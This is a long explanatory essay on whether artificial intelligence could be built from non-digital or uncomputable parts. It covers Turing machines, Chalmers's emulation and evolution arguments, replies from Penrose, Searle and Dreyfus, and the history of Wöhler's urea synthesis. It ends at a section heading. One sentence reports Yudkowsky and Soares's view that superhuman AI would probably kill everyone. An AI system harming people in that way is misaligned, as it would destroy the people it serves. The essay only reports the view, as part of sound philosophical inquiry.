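# Could artificial intelligence be built from non-computational parts, and is the human level of intelligence special?

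## What "non-computational parts" means

Artificial intelligence today nearly always means a program on a digital computer, a machine that manipulates discrete symbols according to stored instructions. But the idea of a built intelligence does not require a digital computer. Engineers have made calculating machines from gears, flowing water and continuously varying voltages, and some scientists suspect that the brain relies on physical processes that no digital computer could reproduce.

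People who expect machines to match human intelligence and then surpass it tend to assume three things:

- People can build intelligence, because it is an ordinary physical process.
- An AI can be a digital computer. (Some go further and say that it must be one.)
- There is no special human point: human intelligence is neither close to the maximum nor a level at which machines must stop.

Someone can hold any one of these views without holding the rest. The physicist Roger Penrose thinks the brain is a physical mechanism that uses quantum processes no digital computer can reproduce. Someone who agrees with him can still expect engineers to build an intelligence one day from something other than a digital computer. Someone else might accept that a digital computer can match human intelligence but doubt that anything could greatly exceed it. Arguments about these views often go wrong because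 "non-computational" can mean at least four different things.

### Intelligence, judged by behaviour

Intelligence here means the ability to achieve goals across many kinds of situation. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue could beat the best human player but couldn't drive a taxi, so it had very little of this ability. The goals must vary as well as the environments. Cockroaches thrive in more environments than most animals do, but they pursue only a few goals. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter have turned a definition of this kind into a formula, but the verbal definition is enough to explain what "non-computational" means.

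The definition depends only on what a system does. Alan Turing (1950) took a similar approach in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, where he replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Typing hides the machine's body, and Turing saw no point in making a thinking machine look human. His game is narrower than the definition because it rewards resemblance to a human being. He conceded that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what people do, and such a machine could lose the game. Winning is therefore good evidence of intelligence, though losing proves little.

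Neither the game nor the definition settles whether a machine feels anything. The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson argued in 1949 that no machine would equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of emotions it felt. Turing answered that, on the extreme version of this view, the only way to know that a machine thinks is to be the machine, and that the same standard would leave each of us unsure whether anyone else thinks. He imagined an oral examination in which a machine defends its word choices in a sonnet line by line, and doubted that Jefferson would still dismiss the performance. This is a good reply to someone who denies that the machine is intelligent, but the performance is much weaker evidence that the machine feels anything. Turing accepted that consciousness was still a mystery, but thought nobody has to solve it before asking what machines can do.

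Claims about materials can also concern either consciousness or intelligence, and the two are easy to confuse. Fitz (2025), in *Testing the Machine Consciousness Hypothesis*, investigates the hypothesis that consciousness is "substrate-free", meaning that any suitably organised computational system could have it. A reader can reject that hypothesis and still accept the corresponding claim about intelligence, because a machine that planned better than any person and felt nothing would be intelligent by the behavioural definition.

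### Turing machines and computable functions

In 1936 Turing described an imaginary device, now called a Turing machine, that serves as the standard measure of what computers can do. It has a tape divided into squares, each holding one symbol, and a head that reads one square at a time. The machine is always in one of a finite number of states. Its whole program is a finite table of rules. At each step, the rule for the current state and the symbol under the head specifies which symbol the head writes, whether it moves one square left or right, and which state the machine enters next.

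The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* gives a table for a machine that adds two whole numbers. Each number is a row of 1s, with one more 1 than the number itself, so zero is a single 1. A 0 separates the two rows.

| State | Reads | Writes | Moves | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | right | B |
| B | 1 | 1 | right | B |
| B | 0 | 1 | right | C |
| C | 1 | 1 | left | C |
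| C | 0 | 0 | right | D |
| D | 1 | 0 | right | stop |

To add 2 and 1, the machine starts on the leftmost 1 of the tape 111011. In state A it erases that 1, which leaves 011011. In state B it moves right to the gap between the numbers and fills it, giving 011111. In state C it moves back to the left end of the row of 1s, and in state D it erases one more 1. The tape now reads 001111, and four 1s stand for 3. Filling the gap adds one 1 and the erasures remove two, which leaves one more 1 than the sum.

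A function is computable if some Turing machine, given any input, prints the correct output and stops. Addition of whole numbers is computable because a fixed set of rules handles every possible pair. The definition allows unlimited tape and time, so a function counts as computable even if working it out would take more memory than anyone could make from all the atoms in the universe. For the same reason, a proof that a function is *not* computable is a strong result, and a faster chip would not change it.

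Some functions are uncomputable. Turing proved that no machine can correctly determine, from the description of any given Turing machine, whether it will ever print a particular symbol. In *The Broad Conception of Computation*, the philosopher Jack Copeland mentions a problem that sounds even easier, which is deciding whether two numbers are equal when each is given as a program that outputs its digits forever. Comparing digits can reveal a difference, but if the numbers are equal, the comparison never ends. This is only the intuition, since a proof must also rule out every other method. Most functions are uncomputable, because every program is a finite string of symbols, so all programs fit in one infinite list, and there are more functions than any such list can hold.

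Turing also showed that one machine, the universal Turing machine, can simulate any other Turing machine if its tape contains a description of that machine. Modern digital computers are universal in this sense, apart from their limited memory. Asking whether a Turing machine could do something is therefore the same as asking whether a digital computer could do it, given enough memory and time.

The Church–Turing thesis holds that a Turing machine can carry out any calculation that a person could do by following a finite list of exact instructions. The evidence for it is very good. In the 1930s, several mathematicians independently defined this kind of calculation in quite different ways, and all their definitions picked out the same functions. As Copeland notes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997), modern versions extend this claim about human calculation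 to fundamental physics and the mind. One of these, the physical Church–Turing thesis, says that a Turing machine can reproduce the behaviour of any physical system. Copeland complains that philosophers and cognitive scientists routinely credit Turing with a claim about all possible machines, when his claim was about people following rules.

### Four senses of "non-computational"

In its mildest sense, "non-computational" means *non-digital*. An analogue machine, for example, operates directly with continuous quantities such as voltages or water levels. Whether a machine is digital depends on which physical differences matter to its operation. Turing remarked that everything really moves continuously, and that we call a light switch "on" or "off" because we can ignore the positions in between. Non-digital machines can still compute. The philosopher Corey Maley treats analogue computation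 as a paradigm in its own right and warns against mistaking features of digital machines for features of computation in general. *Analog Computation and Representation* (2020) adds that a computer is analogue because of how it represents numbers, and that continuity alone is not enough. Quantum computers are also non-digital, at least by the classical definition, since their basic units can occupy blends of 0 and 1. But Copeland points out that the standard quantum algorithms compute only functions that a Turing machine can compute.

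A system is *non-symbolic* if it does not work by applying explicit rules to explicit symbols. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI research, proposed that natural minds are intelligent because they are symbol systems of the right kind. Connectionists, who model thinking with networks of simple neuron-like units, disagreed. The philosopher Tim van Gelder later classed connectionism as non-computational, but Eliasmith (1997), in *Computation and Dynamical Models of Mind*, objected that this misuses the word. Connectionists regard themselves as studying a kind of computation, and two of the best known, Patricia Churchland and Terrence Sejnowski, called their book *The Computational Brain*. Eliasmith seems right about the usage. A neural network may contain no explicit rule for anything it has learned, yet it can run on a laptop whose chip executes one exact instruction after another.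 So even if thought is not explicit reasoning with symbols, a digital computer might still be able to think.

In the strictest sense, a non-computational part is *uncomputable*, meaning that no Turing machine could reproduce what it does. Such a part need not be analogue or lack rules, as one of Copeland's imaginary machines shows. Imagine an ordinary Turing machine whose tape already holds the infinitely many digits of two uncomputable numbers. An ordinary program can add them digit by digit, from left to right. The machine is digital and follows its rules at every step, yet it writes out a number that no Turing machine with a finite input could produce. All the extra power comes from the tape, which nobody knows how to fill. Copeland says that nothing known rules out building machines that exceed Turing machines, or the possibility that the brain is one. This is a modest claim that these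 possibilities have not been refuted, and his examples remain notional.

Finally, a part may be *non-computing*, meaning that it does not compute at all, although a computer may be able to model it. For example, a program can forecast a river's flow even though the river calculates nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* (2010) shows how hard it is to draw this line. Suppose a rock warms in the morning sun, one degree at a time. If we label its successive temperatures 0, 1, 0, 1, its history matches that of an electronic gate that keeps inverting its own output. On the simplest account of computation, which requires only such a match, the rock has computed. Stricter accounts also require that the match would have held under other conditions, and it would not have, because the rock cools in the evening. Others require that the states represent something,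 or that the system be a mechanism whose function is to process such states.

What counts as non-computational depends on the account of computation. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that, on a loose enough account, any sufficiently complex object implements practically any computation. That would leave nothing non-computing and make the label useless. Most philosophers in the debate reject the loose account for that reason, but they have not agreed on a replacement. Kersten (2026), reviewing a recent attempt in *Neal G. Anderson & Gualtiero Piccinini’s The Physical Signature of Computation*, still finds it harder than one might expect to justify the intuition that laptops compute and buckets of water don't.

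The table sorts five examples by these senses.

| Part | Non-digital | Non-symbolic | Uncomputable | Non-computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop | no | no | no | no |
| Analogue circuit that solves equations | yes | yes | no known case | no |
| Culture of living neurons | yes | probably | disputed | disputed |
| Watt governor | yes | yes | no | disputed |
| Penrose's quantum process (hypothetical) | yes | yes | yes, by hypothesis | disputed |

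Neurons grown in a dish count as non-computational if the term means "not a discrete-state machine". Turing observed that the nervous system is not such a machine, because a small error in the size of an incoming impulse can make a large difference to the outgoing one. Whether neurons in brains compute, and whether they do anything uncomputable, is disputed, and the same disputes apply to neurons in a dish.

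The Watt governor, which James Watt invented in the late eighteenth century, regulates the speed of a steam engine. The engine turns a spindle with two hinged, weighted arms. When the engine speeds up, the arms swing outward and close the throttle; when it slows, they drop and open it. A digital controller could do the same job by measuring the speed, comparing it with a target and calculating a correction. The governor has no such separate steps. Van Gelder argued that the angle of its arms does not even represent the engine's speed, and he offered the governor as a model of how minds might work without computing. Eliasmith accepts the description of the governor but rejects its use as a model of the mind. He argues that Turing machines form an exactly defined class, whereas nobody has said what makes a mind "relevantly similar" to a governor.

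Others have contested the example itself. *Predictions in the eye of the beholder* (2020) redescribes the governor in terms of active inference, a theory that explains behaviour through prediction. In *Embodied Cognition as Analog Computation*, Isaac thinks that people rely too much on intuitions about such simple devices, and that analogue computers, such as the water-driven MONIAC, are a better analogy for cognition. Anyone who thinks computation is just causal structure must also count the governor as computing something. These disputes don't affect what an engineer can do with a governor, or the fact that a digital computer can simulate one.

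If Penrose's process exists, it would be non-computational in the strictest sense. Under Copeland's broad definition, a machine that used it could still count as a computer, though not a classical one. The last "disputed" in the table is therefore mostly a disagreement about what "computer" means, while the entry beside it is a claim about physics.

### Substrate independence and multiple realizability

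Substrate independence is the claim that intelligence depends on a system's organisation and not on its material. Multiple realizability is the weaker claim that different materials can perform the same function. Timekeeping is multiply realizable, since a pendulum, a quartz crystal and a candle marked with lines can all do it. But these clocks have almost no organisation in common, and each relies on a particular property of its material. A steel copy of the candle, with the same shape and lines, would not keep time because it would not burn down.

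Addition is different because the six rules above do not specify what a 1 is made of. Ink, punched holes or magnetised spots would all serve. Electricity is not essential either. Turing's example was Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, a nineteenth-century design for a digital computer that would have run on wheels and cards, and he used it to argue that it does not matter that brains and modern computers both use electricity. Philosophers call processes like addition "medium-independent" or "substrate neutral". Some materials, such as smoke, would still work poorly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the material needs enough independent ways of varying, and the machine must be able to reach and control them.

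If intelligence consists entirely in computation, it can be built from any material that can carry out that computation. If it does not, it may be more like timekeeping, where several materials work, each for its own reasons, and many others fail. Artificial intelligence could then still be possible in some material other than living tissue, but whether silicon would work would remain an open question.

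### What counts as building

Turing ran into this problem in the third section of his paper. He wanted to permit every engineering technique, to admit a machine whose makers could not satisfactorily describe how it worked because they had built it by experiment, and to exclude human beings born in the usual manner. These conditions conflicted because biologists might one day rear a complete person from a single skin cell. Turing thought this would deserve the very highest praise, but he did not want to call it "constructing a thinking machine". He therefore stopped requiring that every technique be permitted and admitted only digital computers, which had prompted the interest in thinking machines at the time.

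Turing was choosing which machines to discuss, not arguing that other machines cannot think. His rule is also broader than necessary. A rule against rearing whole organisms would have excluded a person grown from a skin cell, but Turing's rule also excludes analogue machines and devices with living parts. He believed that little was lost, because a universal digital computer can mimic any discrete-state machine, speed aside. This reasoning does not cover continuous systems, which by his own account include the nervous system, so he needed a separate argument that an interrogator could not exploit the difference between them and digital computers.

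A looser rule works better for machines with unusual parts. People build something when they choose and arrange its parts, or set up the process that arranges them, whether or not they understand the result. A neural network that engineers train but cannot explain clearly counts as built, as does a device in which a laboratory connects living neurons to electrodes for its own purposes. A person raised from a skin cell does not count, because the organism's own development does nearly all of the arranging. The boundary between these cases is blurred, but the more a laboratory leaves its tissue to organise itself, the weaker the case that the laboratory built the result.

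## The argument that intelligence can be built

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, gives two arguments that people will build an intelligence equal to their own, one starting from the brain and the other from evolution. Both are part of a longer argument that machines will far exceed human intelligence, but they can stand alone. By "AI" Chalmers means an artificial system at least as intelligent as an average human, and he judges intelligence by behaviour.

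He qualifies his conclusions in two ways. He says AI will arrive "before long", by which he means within centuries, and "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent beings from using an ability they have, such as a nuclear war or a decision to ban the research.

### Copying the brain

Chalmers calls the first one the emulation argument:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. Before long, we will have the capacity to emulate this machine.
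3. If we emulate it, there will be AI.

It follows that, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

In this argument, a machine is a complex system whose parts behave and interact according to laws. Every other organ of the body appears to be a machine in this sense, and Chalmers sees no reason to treat the brain as an exception. Emulating the brain means simulating its internal processes in enough detail to approximately reproduce its patterns of behaviour. This makes the third premise hard to deny, because a system that behaves roughly as a person does across the same range of situations has roughly a person's intelligence, even if it lacks other human qualities.

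Most of the difficulty lies in the second premise. Chalmers supports it partly by claiming that a physical simulation can follow microscopic processes as closely as we like, so we could emulate any machine by simulating its smallest parts. If the simulation runs on a digital computer, this claim is close to the physical Church–Turing thesis. He also points out that biologists are getting better at understanding and simulating the body's machinery, and he sees no limit to this progress.

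Simulating a brain atom by atom would be impossible in practice. Topper (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Possible?*, estimates that a brain contains trillions of trillions of atoms, far more than any realistic computer could track. An emulation would have to work at a coarser level, perhaps cells and their connections, without losing anything that matters for intelligent behaviour.

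Topper took a further worry from the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus. A soap bubble settles into the shape with the smallest surface without calculating anything, whereas a computer may need a lot of computing power to find the same shape. If the brain produces intelligent behaviour in a similar way, the brain's existence tells us little about how much computing the same behaviour would take. Topper later rejected this argument, having come to doubt that bubbles find their shapes without computation. It still seems right that a process can happen easily in nature and take a great deal of computing power to simulate.

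Chalmers answers worries about cost and complexity by allowing plenty of time. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, his response to 26 commentaries on his article, Chalmers (2012) expects that by the end of this century we will be able to simulate individual cells and their changing connections very well. He allows another century for whatever else matters inside neurons and in the brain's overall layout, and a third century for the body and its surroundings. He calls these "seat-of-the-pants estimates".

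### Using the brain's own physics

Some critics think no amount of time would help. In *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, J. R. Lucas (1961) used Gödel's incompleteness theorem to argue that minds cannot be explained as machines. Penrose used the same theorem in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994) to argue that human thought is uncomputable. Dreyfus argued that intelligent behaviour does not come from following rules.

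Chalmers thinks all three are wrong, and he answered Penrose at length in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics* (1995). His 2010 reply does not depend on refuting them, because, as he points out, his argument does not require an AI to be a computational system. If the brain is a physical mechanism that relies on some special process, the critics have given no reason to think we can't build an artificial system that uses the same process.

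The reply to Dreyfus requires almost no concession. Chalmers reads him as denying that the brain manipulates symbols by rules, which leaves room for processes like those in connectionist networks. These are non-computational only in the sense of being non-symbolic, and a digital computer can run them. In *What Computers Can't Do*, Dreyfus (1972) himself accepted that a digital machine can simulate even an analogue computer, provided that a precise mathematical function relates the analogue computer's output to its input. If the brain is an analogue machine of that kind, the emulation argument still holds, apart from the question of what resources the emulation would need.

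Penrose's process, on the other hand, is uncomputable, so a digital simulation would miss it however fine the detail. That removes Chalmers's main support for the second premise, and the argument has to change. A version that fits his reply would run as follows:

1. The human brain is a machine, and its intelligence depends on a physical process that no digital computer can reproduce.
2. Before long, we will be able to find this process and control it in a device.
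3. If we control it in the right way, there will be AI.

Building intelligence from an unknown, uncomputable process would be much harder than emulating a brain. Emulation is appealing partly because it could succeed without much theory. When the AI researcher Igor Aleksander objected that designing a superhuman intelligence would require complete self-knowledge, Chalmers answered that engineers could copy a brain by brute force, then experiment on the copy to work out how it functions. This is possible because a universal computer can run any sufficiently detailed description, including the parts that nobody understands. There is no comparable general-purpose machine for an unknown, uncomputable process. Engineers would have to identify the process among everything else that happens in living tissue, learn which materials and conditions sustain it, and connect it to the rest of the device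 so that it contributed to behaviour.

A complete physical copy of a brain would contain the process even if nobody had identified it. But no one can assemble a brain molecule by molecule, and if a laboratory grew one instead, the tissue would mostly arrange itself as it developed, as with Turing's example of a person grown from a skin cell. Somewhat encouragingly, billions of people sustain the process at body temperature on ordinary food, so it can't depend on very rare materials or extreme conditions.

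The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord thought he could prove that the project was impossible. He argued that a machine with the power of a Turing machine can never create one with greater power, and that human minds have this greater power while AI is limited to that of a Turing machine. Chalmers replied that computation theory rules out only a very limited kind of creation, in which a machine uses nothing but its own resources and its digital inputs and outputs. If a digital computer could also observe and manipulate natural processes, for example by controlling laboratory equipment, its instructions would be computable, but the equipment might still assemble something that does what no Turing machine can.

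Chalmers saw little reason to believe that AI would be limited even if human minds exceed Turing machines. We are presumably natural systems, so natural processes would have to explain our extra power, and he saw no obvious reason why we couldn't use those processes in an artefact. This is a good answer to a supposed proof that such an artefact is impossible, but it gives much weaker support to the claim that anyone will succeed in building one.

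### What the critics concede

Penrose accepts the main point of Chalmers's reply. He told Times Higher Education, in *The ascendancy of man*, that something in how the physical world behaves could in principle let us build a genuinely intelligent device, if we knew how to harness it. The device would not be human and might not even be biological, but it certainly would not work by computing. In Edge's *Consciousness Involves Noncomputable Ingredients*, he places consciousness within physics but beyond the physics we know now, so engineers would have to wait for a new theory before they could build such a device. John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, reviewed *Shadows of the Mind* in *Awareness and Understanding in Computer Programs* (1995) and likewise took Penrose to be arguing that nobody can construct artificial minds without new physics.

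John Searle objects that running a program is not enough for understanding. He imagines a person who knows no Chinese, locked in a room with Chinese symbols and an English rule book for matching them. People outside pass in questions, and by following the rules the person gives answers as good as a native speaker's, yet still understands no Chinese. Searle assumes the intelligent behaviour, so his objection does not count against AI as Chalmers defines it. Chalmers therefore sets it aside, adding that machines with apparently superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they understood anything.

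Searle also believes that some artefacts could think. In *Can Computers Think?*, he says that a man-made machine matching a human being molecule for molecule would presumably think, because duplicating the causes would presumably duplicate the effects. This commits him to very little, since the machine is an exact copy of a person. But he had already gone further in 1980, when he allowed that a quite different chemistry might also produce a mind. He thought only evidence could settle this, just as it would settle whether photosynthesis is possible without the chemistry of chlorophyll.

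Searle anticipated a reply much like Chalmers's, that engineers will eventually build devices with whatever causal processes a mind requires, and that these devices will be artificial intelligence. His only objection was that this made the thesis trivial by redefining "artificial intelligence" as anything that artificially produces thought, when he had set out to refute the definite claim that thinking is computation. This objection is reasonable in a debate about programs, but it does not undermine Chalmers's argument, because Chalmers wants to know whether such devices will exist.

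Who counts as a sceptic depends on the definition of AI. In *The Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence*, Olson (2019) uses the term only for genuine thought or consciousness in electronic digital computers, so he excludes artificially created biological intelligence, such as Frankenstein's monster. Searle and Penrose deny that AI is possible in Olson's sense, but neither denies that it is possible in Chalmers's.

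Dreyfus argued that recognising patterns is a bodily skill, in which a sense of the whole shapes our perception of the parts. If you reach for water and get a mouthful of milk, at first you taste neither, because you have no idea what you are tasting. Only when you think of milk can you notice whether it is fresh or sour. Dreyfus thought that a digital computer could not work like this, because it has to build up from separate and definite pieces of data. The possibility of AI therefore depended on whether there could be an artificial agent with a body. He conceded in a parenthesis that this question was philosophically interesting only for robots run by digital computers, since he assumed that one could in principle construct such an agent from components "sufficiently like those which make up a human being".

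The computer scientist Anthony Oettinger quoted this sentence in his preface to the book, as evidence that Dreyfus did not place the mind beyond the reach of science. But "sufficiently like" is vague. Dreyfus mentions the view of Donald MacKay, whom he counted as a computer expert, that some kind of "wet" engineering might prove inevitable, which suggests that Dreyfus had something close to living tissue in mind. According to the abstract of Dreyfus's later book *Mind Over Machine* (1986), a device with human-like intelligence would also need a body and a social upbringing more or less like ours. Chalmers replies to critics who stress the body and culture that engineers can provide them, by giving the AI a robotic body and surrounding it with other intelligent systems.

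Lucas's position is harder to classify. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*, if his argument is correct, nobody can build a machine with the same cognitive abilities as humans. This follows only if every machine we could build is equivalent to a Turing machine. Lucas has allowed for exceptions, saying that we might one day create something of silicon with a mind of its own, just as we now have children with minds of their own. He told Simply Charly that AI researchers call his victory narrow because they imagine artificial intelligences that are not Turing machines. He also claimed that they had largely conceded his point about Turing machines, which is doubtful.

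### Whether the brain is more than a machine

A dualist, who believes that some aspects of the mind are non-physical, can reject Chalmers's first premise. But dualism alone is not enough, because if consciousness is non-physical and has no effect on behaviour, a copy of the brain's machinery will behave the same with or without it. The objection requires a stronger view, in the tradition of Descartes, that non-physical processes change what the brain does, and that nobody can emulate these processes or produce them artificially.

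Chalmers has some sympathy with dualism about consciousness, but he sees little evidence for the strong form. The evidence so far suggests the brain is mechanical. Even if consciousness helps to cause behaviour, he sees little reason to think we could not emulate its role. He does not regard the matter as settled, because we know so little about the brain and consciousness.

Human reproduction is awkward for the strong dualist. As far as anyone can tell, parents contribute only physical ingredients, and a mind reliably appears. If the right physical arrangement is enough for a non-physical mind to appear, an artefact with the same arrangement should have one too. A religious dualist could answer that God gives each child a soul and would not give one to an artefact. This is consistent, but it depends on a belief about God's choices that brain science cannot test.

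### Possible in nature and possible for us

Even if the brain is a machine and physics allows an artificial equivalent, people may not be able to build one, just as nobody knows how to build the Sun even though stars are physically possible.

The phrase "absent defeaters" can hide this gap. Chalmers assumes that beings who have a capacity will use it if they are sufficiently motivated and in reasonably favourable circumstances. In a footnote he admits that the line between unfavourable circumstances and a missing capacity is blurry, and that a shortage of resources could fall on either side. In his 2012 reply he lists resource limitations among the defeaters. Physicists might identify Penrose's process and find that controlling it takes more energy than our civilisation can supply. If this counts as a defeater, the claim that there will be AI absent defeaters could still be true even though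 there will never be any AI.

"Before long" has a similar problem. Chalmers's figure of three centuries is a guess about how quickly people will learn to simulate cells, brains and their surroundings. It doesn't cover the time needed to find and control a process that nobody has identified. Someone who agrees with Penrose about the brain can therefore accept that AI is possible in principle, but the emulation argument gives them no reason to expect it within centuries.

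### What evolution tells us

Chalmers's evolutionary argument does not rely on simulation at all:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
2. If evolution produced human-level intelligence, then we can produce AI before long.

It again follows that, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long. We have intelligence and foresight, which evolution lacked, so we should be able to produce intelligence much faster than it did. The premises do not mention computers, so the argument applies to a device made of any material. Chalmers also offers a version in which evolution produced intelligence "mechanically and nonmiraculously". This makes it easier to accept the second premise, that if evolution could produce intelligence, so can we, but anyone who thinks that evolution had supernatural help or extraordinary luck must now deny the first premise, that evolution produced intelligence in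 this way.

It is hard to rule out that intelligence evolved on Earth by luck. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) compares two hypotheses. On the first, a smooth path of small improvements leads from simple nervous systems to human-level brains, and most planets with life eventually produce human-level intelligence. On the second, workable designs are so rare that only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life produces it. Intelligence did evolve on the one planet with life that we have examined, but anyone who asks the question must live on a planet where it evolved. Observers would therefore find that it had evolved on their planet whether this was easy or almost impossible. This is an observation selection effect, in which the conditions for making an observation determine what the observer will find.

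How much it damages the evolutionary argument depends on an unsettled question about how to reason from one's own existence. Under the self-indication assumption, your existence favours hypotheses with more observers. Suppose a trillion planets have life, and every civilisation has the same number of people. If intelligence evolves on all of those planets under one hypothesis and on only one under another, you should favour the first by about a trillion to one. This rescues the evolutionary argument, but Shulman and Bostrom note that some people may object to settling the matter with almost no evidence.

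On the rival self-sampling assumption, you should reason as if you were a random member of the observers who actually exist. All of them live on planets where intelligence evolved, so your own case favours neither hypothesis and other evidence is needed. Octopuses provide some, because our existence guarantees that our own ancestors became intelligent but not that a separate line of animals would become clever too.

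In slides on the subject, Shulman reasons that octopuses, crows and elephants all evolved their intelligence from a flatworm-like ancestor, so that much evolution was probably fairly easy. Any extraordinary luck would then have come either later, in the step from the intelligence of a chimpanzee or crow to that of a human, or earlier, if the flatworm-like ancestor happened to have an unusually extendable kind of brain. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that, without the self-indication assumption, intelligence may still be exceedingly hard to evolve. But the evidence rules out many of the ways in which it could be hard, so they think evolution should still raise our confidence in human-level AI.

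Shulman and Bostrom also consider whether engineers could rerun evolution inside a digital computer. They estimate that the world's animals have roughly 10²⁵ neurons in total. Simulating that many over a billion years of evolution, in one year of running time, would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second, depending on how detailed the simulation is. (Multiplying their figures gives a low end nearer 10³⁴.) The fastest supercomputer at the time performed 10¹⁶, and they calculate that even another century of growth at the usual rate would not close the gap. Engineers could greatly reduce the computation by selecting directly for intelligence, because much of natural selection acted on other traits, such as those that immune systems and parasites evolved against each other. But Shulman and Bostrom cannot say whether the reduction would be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude.

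Chalmers replied that artificial evolution need not repeat the history of life and could reach intelligence by a quite different route. On luck, he was fairly sympathetic to the self-indication assumption and agreed that the octopus is evidence that intelligence evolves easily. But he accepted that the doubts were serious enough to make the evolutionary argument secondary to the argument from emulation.

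This ranking makes sense if the brain is computable. Engineers who copy a working brain don't have to repeat the luck that produced it, so the selection effect does not weaken the emulation argument. But if the brain relies on an uncomputable process, digital computers cannot emulate it, and the evolutionary argument becomes more important. Natural selection would have produced brains that use this process without anyone understanding the physics, which is some reason to think that we could build something that uses it too. This reason is weaker if evolution was extremely lucky, but we, unlike evolution, would have working brains to examine.

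## Analogies from chemistry, flight and digestion

Many people who expect machines to think rely on a simpler argument than either of Chalmers's. They argue that because chemists made in a flask what had previously come only from animals, and engineers built machines that fly, somebody will one day build a machine that thinks. Sceptics use analogies too, such as a simulated storm, which gets nobody wet. These analogies are easy to stretch too far, because each copy shares only some features with the original. A copy may differ in origin, material or mechanism, or it may only represent the original.

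### Mystery and the vital force

In *Special Behavior is Built out of Mundane Parts*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use examples from history to argue that superhuman AI is possible. They think such an AI would probably kill everyone. Their main example is vitalism, the view that living things depend on a special force that lifeless matter lacks. In 1828 the German chemist Friedrich Wöhler made urea, a component of urine, in the laboratory. Yudkowsky and Soares describe this as the first time mere chemistry duplicated a product of biology.

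Yudkowsky and Soares also quote Lord Kelvin, a pioneer of thermodynamics, who wrote that life's influence on matter was "infinitely beyond the range of any scientific inquiry hitherto entered on". Kelvin was thinking of free will and of how generations of plants grow from a single seed. He had never seen an X-ray image of DNA, or the sliding fibres that contract a muscle. They think he mistook his own ignorance for a fact about living things. If I flip a coin and hide it from you, you don't know how it landed, but there is nothing mysterious about the coin. "Mystery is a property of questions, not a property of answers," they write, and they think intelligence seems mystical today only because nobody understands it in detail.

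This is a good reply to anyone who argues that machines can't be intelligent because nobody understands intelligence. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, the AI researcher Seymour Papert similarly accused Dreyfus of treating a failure to imagine how an algorithm could do something as a reason to believe that no algorithm can. But ignorance isn't evidence that machines can be intelligent either. If you don't know how brains produce intelligence, you may not know whether a digital computer could do the same.

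Yudkowsky and Soares argue briefly that brains are made of parts, that people can in principle understand the parts, and that computers can in principle do the same things. The first two claims support the possibility of a machine of some kind, but the third also requires that a computer can reproduce whatever the parts do. Yudkowsky and Soares add that we know the underlying physics of atoms "in all cases", which Penrose would dispute. Penrose expects a future physical theory to explain what the brain does, so he is not making Kelvin's mistake, and the story of the coin gives him no reason to change his mind.

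### What Wöhler made

Wöhler was trying to make a salt called ammonium cyanate. Two of his methods were to combine cyanic acid with ammonia and to react silver cyanate with ammonium chloride (Ramberg, 2000, *The Death of Vitalism and the Birth of Organic Chemistry*). Each time he got white crystals that did not behave like a salt, and he identified them as urea. According to Memorial University's *The Wöhler Synthesis of Urea (1828)*, heat breaks ammonium cyanate down into ammonia and cyanic acid, which react to form urea. Wöhler wrote excitedly to Jakob Berzelius, with whom he had studied in Sweden, that he could make urea without a kidney.

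Most organic chemistry textbooks tell this story, often claiming that the synthesis ended vitalism, which Ramberg calls a myth. Berzelius congratulated Wöhler, but in 1837 he wrote a 26-page introduction to organic chemistry that described a vital force and never mentioned the urea experiment. The physiologist Johannes Müller doubted that urea was a true organic compound. Chemists at the time were struck that a salt had turned into a compound that had the same composition but was quite unlike a salt. The claim that Wöhler had destroyed the barrier between living and lifeless chemistry first appeared in print in the 1840s, in a history of chemistry by Hermann Kopp, and later writers embellished it.

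The experiment could not have refuted vitalism anyway. It showed that one compound could form without a vital force, but living things might still need the force to make other compounds, or to assemble them into an organism. Ramberg credits the historian Timothy Lipman with pointing out that chemists of the period distinguished "organic" substances from "organized" bodies, meaning whole plants and animals. A vitalist could give up the claim about substances and keep the one about organisms. Kelvin's later remarks fit this pattern. In a 1903 magazine report reproduced by Today in Science History, he says that biologists are coming back to a "vital principle", 75 years after Wöhler's paper. He says that atoms could never form a sprig of moss, a microbe or a living animal by chance.

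Historians have also argued about whether Wöhler started from lifeless ingredients. In 1944 the chemist Douglas McKie argued that Wöhler had not, and credited Hermann Kolbe instead, who made acetic acid from coal in 1845. Others replied that Carl Scheele had prepared cyanate and ammonia from inorganic materials long before. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge in a note that some historians think urea played only a small part in the decline of vitalism. This weakens their argument only slightly, because vitalism about chemical compounds was eventually abandoned, though gradually, as chemists made one compound after another.

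A more serious limitation of the example is that synthetic urea is the same molecule as natural urea. Making it is good evidence that people can make a product of life without a living thing, but no evidence that they could make it from a different material. Nobody can make urea out of silicon, because the result would not be urea. The equivalent in AI would be an artificial brain made of the same chemicals as a natural one, and even Searle accepts that an exact copy of a person would presumably think.

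Wöhler himself wanted to show that two different substances could contain the same elements in the same proportions, as ammonium cyanate and urea do. His experiment is therefore a good example of organisation making a difference when the ingredients stay the same, whereas substrate independence is about changing the ingredients and keeping the organisation.

### Aeroplanes and birds

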